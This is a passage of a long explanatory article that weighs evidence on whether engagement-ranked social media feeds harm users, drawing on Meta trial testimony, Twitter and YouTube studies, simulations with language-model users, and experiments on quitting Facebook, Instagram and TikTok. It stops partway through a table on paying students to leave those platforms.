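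Facebook denied promoting polarising content. A representative told reporters that the company designed its products to increase "meaningful experiences", according to Michigan Public (2021). That describes the aim of the 2018 change but doesn't answer the evidence from Facebook's own researchers about its result. A spokesman, Andy Stone, also said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a fair answer to the claim that the ranking started those divisions, but the ranking could still have made them worse.

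### How small tests can move a product

The 2018 change was a single decision by the chief executive. Most changes to a feed are much smaller, and teams judge them by A/B tests.

Suppose an engineer at a video app wants the next clip to start a second sooner. She tests the change on a random 1 percent of users for two weeks. They watch for 30.06 minutes a day, compared with 30 for everyone else, and complaints don't noticeably increase, so the company adopts the change. Her colleague's next test uses this new version as its baseline, rather than the product of three years ago.

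Each such change raises viewing by 0.2 percent, and 70 of them would raise it by 15 percent. Meta had about that much growth in mind for Instagram. The Daily Journal reported that at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" under which daily use would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026.

The effect on users depends on how viewing time and wellbeing are related. Suppose engineers test 400 changes and keep the 200 that raise viewing time. Each change also moves users' wellbeing up or down, typically by half a percent, and changes that raise viewing time tend slightly to lower wellbeing (a correlation of −0.2). Of every 100 changes the company keeps, 44 make users better off and 56 make them worse off. The average kept change lowers wellbeing by only 0.08 percent, too little for a survey of a few thousand people to detect.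 After 200 such changes, however, wellbeing would be about 15 percent lower on average, even though nobody proposed trading it for viewing time.

If the correlation were +0.2 instead, the same procedure would raise wellbeing by about 17 percent. A growth target is therefore harmful only if the changes that bring growth tend to be bad for people. These numbers are invented. The documents from this year's trials don't contain real ones, but they do show what happened when a company had to choose between growth and a protective feature.

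### A break reminder and other evidence from the 2026 trials

Instagram's "take a break" feature prompts people to stop after they have been scrolling for a while. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified in August 2026 that his team wanted to turn it on automatically for younger teenagers, because few people turn on such features themselves. The team did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*).

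He was testifying in Oakland, California, where four states accuse Meta of designing features that addict children. His account comes closer than the other trial evidence to showing that a growth measure blocked a safety change. But he is only one former employee, and he didn't say how large the expected loss was. Meta has since made the reminder the default for teenagers, as part of the separate teen accounts it launched in 2024, after the states had sued. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, objected in court that the states' lawyer was focusing on one of many safety features.

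A 2016 email gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. Instagram's minimum age is 13, but an internal study of children aged roughly 10 to 12 found that the younger they started using the app, the better long-term retention was. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that a 2018 internal document advised that to win with teenagers, Meta must "bring them in as tweens".

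Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that he had at some point stopped giving teams specific goals for time spent, and that people naturally do more of what they find valuable. He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. Most of the documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. But in a 2022 performance review, Mosseri described his main goal as keeping Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".

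Lawyers chose these documents to win a case, so they are not a fair sample of Meta's decisions. They establish that growth in teenagers' use was a goal and that it sometimes outweighed safety, but they can't show how often this happened or how much harm followed.

### Did Twitter users want what the ranking chose?

Zuckerberg's defence assumes that people's use of a product shows what they value. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, their comparison of engagement-ranked and chronological timelines on Twitter.

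In February 2023, 806 users judged the top ten tweets from each of their two timelines, mixed in random order. They reported how they felt about the two political sides, what emotions each tweet expressed, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference engagement ranking made, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
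| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

All these differences are statistically significant. The ranking favoured divisive tweets even compared with the tweets from accounts people had chosen to follow. Bouchaud and colleagues similarly found that in early 2023, toxic tweets were about 49 percent more common in people's timelines than among all the tweets posted by the accounts they followed.

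Users liked the ranked selection slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without the ranking. Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For political content, then, the company's measure of success conflicted with what users said they wanted. If that pattern is typical, a target such as time spent could improve most of a feed while making its political content worse.

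The study covers only one platform over two weeks, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. What people say they want is also an imperfect standard. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by readers' stated preferences, the feed became less angry, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. Comparing the algorithmic feed with the chronological one may also understate the algorithm's long-term influence, because if creators had already learned to write angrier tweets, those tweets would appear in both feeds.

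### What could restrain a growth target?

A company that makes its users miserable may lose them. "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," a Facebook employee said in an internal training video about the 2018 change. Platforms have sometimes acted on this fear. YouTube used to rank videos by how likely people were to click on them, which filled the site with misleading thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to ranking by expected viewing time. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so the longer test gave the company a reason to send fewer in order to meet its growth target.

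In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had fallen. Yet tests that August found that the new ranking had mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day, so people kept coming back despite being less satisfied, at least for a few months.

A few years later, Facebook trained a model on users' answers about which posts were "bad for the world". According to Narayanan, the first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so the company used a weaker one. Users' dislike of such posts would have protected them only if they had kept opening the app at least as often as before.

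Averages can also hide dissatisfaction. In an internal survey that both sides cited at the Oakland trial, one in five teenagers said they felt worse after using Meta's apps, while 41 percent felt positive. A product with results like these can grow for years, because it pleases about twice as many people as it upsets. The people it upsets may also keep using it if their friends are there, or if feeling worse makes them use it more, as Lubin and Gilbert suspect.

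Advertisers have more power than any single user, since they provided nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020. A brand has good reason to object when its advertisement appears beside a racist post, but a moderator can solve that problem by removing the post. A bicycle company has much less reason to object when Ana's sister watches thirty harmless mountain-biking clips a day, since she is the viewer it wants to reach. Some advertisers even exploit the same kind of ranking as creators who profit from outrage. Narayanan cites advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus because disgusting pictures attract a few extra clicks.

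Neither users nor advertisers have much reason to react to harm that falls on other people. Someone who enjoys false stories about an election may be a satisfied customer. If those stories weaken democracy, the damage reaches both groups in an A/B test (a problem called interference), so even a test lasting years might find no difference in how many people quit.

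## Could the harm come from user demand or the network instead of the ranking?

Ranking plays a part in every loop described so far, but two rival explanations give it a much smaller role. The demand explanation is that people look for extreme or upsetting material and the ranking merely gives them what they want. The network explanation is that the harm comes from how users share posts and choose whom to follow, and that it would arise under almost any ranking.

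### Who watches extremist videos?

YouTube has said that its recommendations account for 70 percent of viewing time, but a click on a recommendation doesn't prove that the recommendation caused the viewing. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. She might have searched for a hat anyway. Someone who clicks on a recommended white nationalist video may likewise have come to YouTube to find one.

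*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) examined how people reach such videos. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record what they watched on YouTube and what the site recommended to them, for a median of 133 days. The researchers combined lists from academics, journalists and anti-hate groups to identify 290 extremist channels. They also identified 322 "alternative" channels, which try to legitimise discredited views by presenting them as marginalised.

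Only 6 percent of participants watched anything from an extremist channel. About seven people, or 0.6 percent of participants, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on those channels. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent of the views.

These viewers' attitudes also predated the viewing the study recorded. Many participants had answered questions about sexism and race in 2018. In the researchers' statistical model, a person with the lowest hostile sexism score would watch extremist channels for about five seconds a week, and a person with the highest score would watch them for 51 minutes.

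Chen and colleagues also used a strict definition of a rabbit hole, in which a viewer follows a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to that channel or any other of its type. Such cases made up only 0.01 percent of video visits, but they happened to 3 percent of participants, and 1 percent of participants reached an extremist channel this way. If 1 percent of YouTube's 250 million American users did the same, that would be 2.5 million people in about five months.

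### What would they have watched without choosing?

A stronger test of the demand explanation compares viewers with bots that start from the same viewing history but then follow YouTube's recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a large American panel, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news. They trained four bots on the first 60 videos of each history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three chose videos by fixed rules: one took the top sidebar recommendation, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

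On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in the person's viewing history. In a regression, 30 more far-right videos in the training period widened the gap between the person and the bot that followed the top sidebar recommendation by about 0.09 points, slightly more than one standard deviation of the partisanship scores.

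The same study found that YouTube's recommendations soon adjusted when bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 moderate videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. This applies to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce what it calls borderline content. Their panel covered only desktop computers, and their bots went through months of viewing in two or three days.

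The comparison can also make recommendations look more moderate than a viewer's choices even when the recommender supplied every video he watched. Suppose three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot that picks at random will choose one of them a tenth of the time, while a committed viewer may choose one every time. The experiment is good evidence that YouTube did not push these viewers further than their own choices took them. But they made those choices on a site full of recommendations, so their histories don't show what they would have watched on a site without any.

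### How far does the demand explanation reach?

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review research on false and extremist content and find the same concentration in many places beyond YouTube. Around the 2016 US election, 1 percent of Twitter users received 80 percent of the exposure to links from dubious websites. For tweets from Russian influence accounts, 1 percent of users received 70 percent of the exposure. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review, told Undark (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024) that people who visit YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are very rare.

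The best example for the view that the harm comes from user demand is Parler, which went offline after the attack on the US Capitol. Its users moved to similar sites, and their overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall. If Parler had created the demand and had to keep sustaining it, consumption should have dropped at least for a while.

Other researchers think the danger is larger. Scientific American describes a vigorous debate and cites a commentary in *Nature* that argues misinformation threatens democracy more than people suppose. The concentration of exposure among a small group doesn't settle the matter, since a few hundred violent extremists can do a great deal of damage. Budak and colleagues themselves want to hold platforms accountable for what happens at the extremes, where exposure is heaviest. They also expect harmful exposure to be higher outside the United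 States and Western Europe, where platforms invest less in moderation and researchers have much less data.

Their review explicitly leaves out mental health and social trust, which are central to Lubin and Gilbert's argument. Few people go looking for material that makes them feel inadequate. Ana's sister wants to see mountain biking, and she feels worse as a side effect. Even when people click on something, that is poor evidence that they want it. In Milli's experiment, Twitter users said they did not want many of the political tweets that the engagement ranking chose for them.

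### Why audits and viewing records disagree

Bot audits have repeatedly found that YouTube's recommendations lead towards partisan or conspiratorial videos, but records of real viewing suggest that most people who watch such videos don't reach them through recommendations. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) ask why, if the algorithm favours extreme content, it doesn't drive people to consume it.

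They answer with a simulation of 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. Centrist items appeal moderately to many users, while far-left and far-right items appeal strongly to a few. The recommender uses collaborative filtering, which suggests what similar people have consumed. To score an item for a user, it finds the ten users with the most similar histories and calculates

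score = sum of (similarity × consumed) ÷ sum of similarity

where "consumed" is 1 if the similar user has consumed the item and 0 if not. The user then picks from 20 recommendations.

In one simulation, new users chose items at random, much as a simple audit bot does. Wherever they started, the recommender showed them more and more far-left and far-right items. For users who started with one far-right item, far-right items rose from about 13 percent of recommendations, close to their 12.5 percent share of the catalogue, to 17 percent in 20 steps.

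In the other simulation, users were more likely to pick items that appealed to them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the results with what the same users would have picked from the whole catalogue with no recommender. On average, users consumed less far-left and far-right material with the recommender than without it. Most users passed over these items, and the system learned from their choices.

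An audit with random clicks therefore measures where a feed leads someone with no tastes, while viewing records show the effect on people who have them. The same thing would happen with any niche subject, whether or not it is extremist, and the paper's example is Japanese carpentry.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their simulation to an existence proof. They tried one set of parameters to show that a simple model can produce both findings, and did not try to reproduce YouTube. The simulated users' tastes also never change, so the simulation can't test whether a feed creates demand. And real people sometimes follow the recommender almost as blindly as the bots do, such as when a tired viewer lets one video run into the next.

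### A platform of simulated users

The network explanation starts from the fact that, on many platforms, users decide much of what other users see. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested how much trouble this can cause by building a small platform with 500 users played by a language model. Each user had a persona based on a real respondent to an American election survey, with an age, income, religion, party and hobbies. Over 10,000 steps, randomly chosen users could write a post about a news story, repost someone else's post, or follow another user.

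Three familiar problems appeared in all or most of the five runs:

- Users sorted themselves by party. The average score on a standard index was −0.84, which means that about 92 percent of follows stayed within a political group.
- Attention became very unequal. A tenth of the posts received 90 percent of the reposts.
- More partisan users attracted slightly more followers. The correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1 percent of the variation, and in one run it was close to zero.

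Larooij and Törnberg overstate the case when they write that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. Half of each user's ten-post timeline came from accounts the user followed, but the other half consisted of strangers' posts that already had many reposts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The version that showed the strangers' posts in chronological order, one of six changes they tried, is a cleaner test of their claim.

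| Change to the platform | Followers of the most popular user | Sorting by party | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | Strong | Slight |
| Chronological order | 56 | No improvement | Larger |
| Fewer widely reposted posts | 132 | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | Little change | Little change |
| More posts showing empathy and reasoning | 168 | Slightly weaker | Much smaller |
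| Hidden repost and follower counts | 190 | Little change | Little change |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | Little change | Little change |

Removing the engagement ranking made attention much more equal, so the ranking had caused a large part of the inequality. But users sorted themselves by party just as strongly without it, and partisan users gained a larger advantage. Promoting empathetic posts reduced both the sorting and the partisan advantage, but it concentrated attention on a narrow set of high-scoring posts.

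Larooij and Törnberg attribute the results to a feedback loop between reposting and following. Suppose Ana follows a friend who angrily reposts a stranger's post attacking people who oppose cyclists. Ana likes the post and follows the stranger. His later posts reach her directly, she reposts some of them, and her followers discover him. People tend to repost what provokes them or suits their side, so those reactions gradually determine who is connected to whom, and therefore what everyone sees.

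If this is right, it counts against the view that engagement ranking causes the harm and gives fairly good support to the view that a feedback loop does, because the cycle runs on people's reactions to posts and no single post has to break a rule. But the simulated platform had no advertisers or growth targets, so the result also undercuts the part of Lubin and Gilbert's argument that blames company directives.

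However, the simulation doesn't establish how much the loop contributed. The language model may have tended to follow people from its persona's own party, in which case the sorting reflects demand. A direct test would remove only reposting, which none of the six changes did. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), which uses a more conventional mathematical model, varied reposting and found that it substantially affects whether and how echo chambers form.

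*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) goes further, presenting a model in which curation can protect against polarisation. If people's opinions can move away from views that differ too much from their own, a platform that does not curate at all becomes the most polarised, because users keep meeting people who repel them. Without this repulsion, the worst a platform can do is preserve moderate divisions and hide them from users. The result therefore depends on an assumption about how people respond to opponents.

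Real networks are also harder to interpret than simulated ones. In *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) point out that studies of echo chambers usually don't distinguish friendly interactions from hostile ones, so a furious reply to an opponent counts as a bridge between the two sides.

### Can language models stand in for users?

Much of the criticism of Larooij and Törnberg's method concerns small design choices. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. Rewriting the players' instructions from a paragraph into a bulleted list with the same meaning cut cooperation by 76 percentage points in one model and changed it by about one point in another.

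Ye and colleagues also simulated an echo chamber with 100 users. A slightly more segregated starting network raised the share of interactions between like-minded users from 46 to 54 percent, which made them the majority. Lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised the share by another 2.6 points. Other choices, such as how much the users remembered, made no significant difference. They regard sensitivity to the starting network as a reasonable property of a social system, but it limits how widely a result from one network applies.

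Larooij and Törnberg repeated the basic simulation with two other language models and got similar patterns. They present their findings as a starting point rather than a conclusion, and their later review of the field is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2026). In *AI Agents Are Not (Yet) a Panacea for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) object that a simulated user can sound convincing without behaving as a person would. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, want researchers to benchmark simulated users against real ones before relying on them.

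One recent comparison of simulated users with people is encouraging. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a collaboration that included Meta, showed 13,835 simulated users real posts from X and tested three ways of increasing their engagement with verified news. Adding news posts to the feed had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable experiment with humans. Moving news to the top of the feed worked best, which suggests that ranking affects even simulated users. But a similar result for news engagement over 20 steps does not show that simulated users form friendships and feuds as people do.

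### Cascades without a recommender

Real platforms without a recommender offer evidence that doesn't depend on simulated people. Narayanan explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a post can go viral without software choosing who sees it, as long as followers can pass it on to their own followers. Twitter worked almost entirely this way before it introduced its ranked feed.

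Private messaging apps are a clearer case of harm without ranking. WhatsApp shows the messages in a chat in the order they arrive, without predicting which ones a person will react to. Yet in 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed people they mistook for kidnappers.

The gain model's formula also fits such a rumour if the gain is the average number of new people to whom each recipient spreads it. Each initial recipient leads to a total of ten recipients at a gain of 0.9 and five at 0.8, so a small drop in people's willingness to forward the message halves its reach. If the gain is above 1, the rumour can keep spreading until there are no new people to reach.

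These killings show that a platform can contribute to terrible harm without ranking. They are weaker evidence that the harm lies in the loop rather than in content, because the rumours were false and dangerous, and a moderator who could have read and removed them early might have saved lives, though WhatsApp's encryption prevents the company from reading messages. The copying that Alvisi and colleagues found in Telegram chats is closer to what Lubin and Gilbert have in mind, because such a habit can sustain itself even if no single message is especially harmful.

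Messaging apps also make a poor control group for Facebook or TikTok. People on WhatsApp mostly hear from friends, relatives and groups they have joined, which may make them trust a rumour more. Harm on WhatsApp shows that harm can occur without ranking, but a feed that ranks by engagement could still add more.

### How could researchers tell the three apart?

If a platform removed one of its parts, the explanations based on user demand, the network and the ranking would each predict a different change in how much harmful material people consume, on the platform and elsewhere.

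| Change | If demand dominates | If the network dominates | If ranking dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off ranking, keep reposts | Little change | Little change | Large fall |
| Remove reposts, keep ranking | Little change | Large fall | Little change |
| Do both, keep search and subscriptions | Little change | Large fall | Large fall |

The tracking has to include other sites, because otherwise users switching sites, as Parler's did, would look like a fall in consumption. The changes also need to apply to whole communities, to avoid the interference that affected the Meta trials.

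Real results would probably show a mix of causes. If ranking doubles a post's audience and reposting doubles it again, the post reaches four times as many people as it would with neither. Removing either one halves the audience, so each seems to account for half of it, but removing both cuts it by only three quarters. Narayanan similarly objects to blaming the algorithm or human nature alone for effects that come from both.

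Demand is the hardest of the three to isolate, because what people want today depends partly on what they saw before. In the gain model, a researcher who first met Ana's sister at the end would record ten units of demand and might find that she searches for the clips herself. The feed would seem to have played no part, even though it had produced nine of them.

The YouTube studies face this difficulty. Hosseinmardi and colleagues assume that viewers' preferences come from outside the system, although their panel members could have used YouTube for years. Chen and colleagues treat a subscription as a sign of demand, but people may subscribe to a channel because YouTube once recommended it, much as people in the X experiment followed accounts the algorithm had shown them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations before 2019 may have introduced some viewers to extremist channels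 and increased their resentment before anyone measured it. Budak and colleagues also concede that feedback makes it hard to separate demand from the algorithm.

Attitudes in Chen's study were fairly stable, which is some evidence against rapid change. The correlation between people's scores in 2018 and 2020 was 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism. But a correlation measures only whether people keep their places relative to one another, so it would stay just as high if everyone became equally more resentful. It could also stay high if only the few heaviest viewers changed.

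Researchers could better separate user demand from the effects of ranking by recruiting people before they join a platform, measuring their interests, and randomly assigning them to different feeds for a year or more. They would then give everyone the same neutral feed and see whether the groups still searched for different things. Any lasting difference would be demand that the feeds had created. This experiment would still miss part of the effect, because a 13-year-old who has never opened Instagram may already want what her classmates came to like through their feeds.

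## How large is the harm to whole populations, and could it be catastrophic?

A teenager who stays off Instagram still goes to school with people who use it. Her friends may show her posts at lunch or make plans in a group chat she can't see. This interference, which also affected the Meta trials, can make an experiment miss most of the harm that a platform does to a population.

### A school where half the students quit

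Suppose every student at a large school uses an app, and researchers measure low mood on a scale where higher scores are worse. The average score is 20. A student's own use accounts for 1 point of her score. Her schoolmates' use accounts for another 3 points, and this part shrinks in proportion as they quit. (The numbers are invented.)

The researchers ask a random half of the students to quit. Those who quit drop to 17.5, because they lose the point from their own use and half of the 3 points from their schoolmates' use. Those who carry on drop to 18.5, because half of their schoolmates have quit. The researchers therefore measure a benefit of 1 point. If the whole school quit, the average would fall to 16, so the total effect is 4 points and the researchers measured a quarter of it.

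Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, defines the two effects separately. In simplified notation, let Y(a, b) be a student's score, where a is 1 if she quits and b is 1 if everyone else quits:

effect of quitting alone = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

effect of everyone quitting = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

These are −1 and −4 in the example. Most published trials estimate something close to the first, but the claim that social media has harmed a generation is about the second.

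The measured effect of quitting alone can even have the wrong sign. If being the only student off the app adds 1.5 points of loneliness, quitting alone raises her loneliness score from 20 to 20.5, and a trial would make the app look good for her. Spillovers can also make the total harm smaller than trials imply. Felton notes that widespread use may pressure companies to remove harmful content, which would benefit everyone.

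Trials also usually test quitting for a few weeks after years of use, whereas the claim is about joining as a child and staying for years. A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may go on doing so for three weeks without the app. Felton argues that small effects in these trials are weak evidence that social media didn't cause the decline in teenagers' mental health, but takes no position on whether it did.

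### Designs that capture more of the effect

Felton recommends randomising whole communities, for instance by asking every student at some schools to stay off social media. Students would still have friends at other schools, and many would ignore the request. An experiment at a few schools also couldn't change what newspapers publish or how companies behave.

Such trials need a great many people. Students at the same school resemble one another, so each additional student from a school adds less information. Statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students per school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 40 schools of 500 students and a ρ of 0.02, the 20,000 students provide as much information as about 1,800 independent ones. That trial would, more often than not, miss an effect of 0.085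 standard deviations, the best estimate of the effect of Facebook's arrival on American students' mental health.

Companies can also use a long-lasting holdout group, withholding new features from a small random group of users for a year or more and then comparing that group with everyone else. In the earlier example of a video app, a holdout group that received none of the 200 changes would reveal their combined 15 percent effect on wellbeing. But its members would still live among people who had the new features, so a holdout deals with slow effects better than with interference.

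A staggered rollout, in which a product reaches different communities at different times, can capture both. Researchers compare changes in people's outcomes in places that have just received the product with changes over the same period in places that don't have it yet. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

### Facebook arrives at American colleges

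Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it opened to the public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the dates it reached 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

After Facebook arrived on college campuses, an index of students' poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. That is about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to a rise in depression from 25 to 27 percent of students. The effect grew with longer exposure throughout the period the data covered, which was up to two and a half years. Because most students on a campus joined quickly, the estimate includes their effects on one another.

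Braghieri and colleagues also estimate, under what they say are relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook's introduction accounts for about 24 percent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. This estimate is much less secure than their main result because it extrapolates from Facebook's first two years to a long period in which the product changed almost completely.

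The likely cause is social comparison. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. These students might therefore have felt that others were having a better time. Facebook's arrival also changed what students believed about their peers' drinking.

However, *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that early Facebook had profiles and friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. The harm therefore can't have come from software that learned from students' reactions and adjusted a feed to suit them. The study is good evidence for Lubin and Gilbert's claim that a social network can harm a population without much rule-breaking content, but it counts against the idea that such harm requires a recommender system. Students may have formed a feedback loop among themselves, for example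 by polishing their profiles after seeing other people's, but the study did not test for one.

### When people leave

The largest experiment on leaving a platform was part of the same Meta project as the trials on political attitudes. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. They offered $150 to a random 27 percent for staying off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and $25 to the rest for staying off for only the first of those weeks. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

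Staying off Facebook improved a combined index of these feelings by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not statistically significant once Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in one review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, and a different index of young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 between 2008 and 2022. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

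People who gave up Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, so the trial compared using Instagram with using those apps. If they opened TikTok instead, it partly compared one ranked feed with another. Deactivation also removes friends' posts, groups and ranking together, so researchers could not tell which of them caused the harm even if the effect were large.

Small average effects can matter in a large population. If mood scores follow a bell curve and a quarter of people are depressed, improving everyone's mood by 0.06 standard deviations reduces the share who are depressed by almost 2 percentage points, or about 19,000 people in every million.

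### How strong is the evidence on teenagers?

Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, that the harm to teenagers is large enough to show up in national statistics. They call the chapter "the case for the prosecution" and urge readers to consult their critics too.

Part of that case rests on trials in which people cut down on social media or quit. *The effects of social media restriction* (2025) pooled 32 of these trials, with 5,544 participants. According to Haidt and Rausch, it found improvements of 0.19 standard deviations in depression, 0.28 in anxiety and 0.22 in wellbeing. These are several times the effects in the much larger Meta trial. People in such trials know they have cut down and may expect to feel better, which could inflate the results. The participants were students and other adults, with an average age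 of 23, so the trials provide little direct evidence about 13-year-olds.

Other reviews have found less. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covered trials in which people gave up social media entirely. According to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, it found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction, and four weeks off worked no better than one. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, not statistically distinguishable from zero. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues objected that he had not considered how long each intervention lasted. Haidt and Rausch cite a reanalysis of his data in which breaks of less than a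 week made people feel worse (by 0.175) and longer ones made them feel better (by 0.156).

Some of these disagreements come from what the reviewers measured, since symptoms of depression and anxiety seem to respond more than life satisfaction does. Others may come from participants who don't follow instructions. In experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, researchers asked young adults to limit themselves to 30 minutes a day. Of the 346 who provided later data, only 10 percent met the limit in even one week, so a null result from such a study mostly reflects the effect of being told to cut down.

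Evidence on teenagers comes mainly from surveys. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. But depressed teenagers may also turn to their phones more. Haidt and Rausch cite studies that followed teenagers over time and found that heavy use predicted later depression, but acknowledge that some studies found effects in both directions.

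They also cite research finding that mental health worsened, especially among girls and young women, after fast internet arrived in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States. These studies cover whole communities, so they include the effects people have on one another. But fast internet also brings games, pornography and television on demand, so it is a crude measure of social media use and an even cruder one of exposure to recommender systems.

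Researchers who think the effects are small often point to a 2022 review of 226 studies, which found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and a broad measure of wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch reply that the same review found correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in anxiety between people, though the link may be stronger among heavy users.

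Much of the harm that Haidt and Rausch count has little to do with feedback loops. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Sexual advances, blackmail and bullying are acute harms, which moderators and limits on contact with strangers can reduce. The total harm to teenagers could therefore be very large even if the loops caused only a small part of it.

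There is much less evidence on social trust, the other outcome that most concerns Lubin and Gilbert. Their own trials measured trust after people had seen single messages. Braghieri and colleagues used a survey about health, and Allcott and colleagues' index covered happiness, depression and anxiety, so neither result shows whether people came to trust one another less. A staggered rollout could answer this if researchers had asked people in each place about trust before the product arrived. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, point out that most research comes from the United States and Western Europe. They are planning a global experiment that covers conflict between groups as well as wellbeing.

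### Paying for everyone to leave

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many people use a platform only because others do, which may explain why they don't quit even if it makes them worse off. The researchers tested this with more than 1,000 American college students.

The students first stated how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then considered a case in which the researchers also asked the other participants at their university to deactivate their accounts. Finally, they put a price on deactivating the accounts of all participants at their university, including their own. They had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it.

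In the table, a positive number means students wanted to be paid to lose the platform, and a negative number means they would pay to be rid of it.

| Average value of four weeks of the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To users, if others carry on | $55 | $47 |
| To users, if others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| To users, if everyone must leave together | −$24 | −$6 |
| To users and nonusers, if everyone must leave together | −$43 | −$9 |

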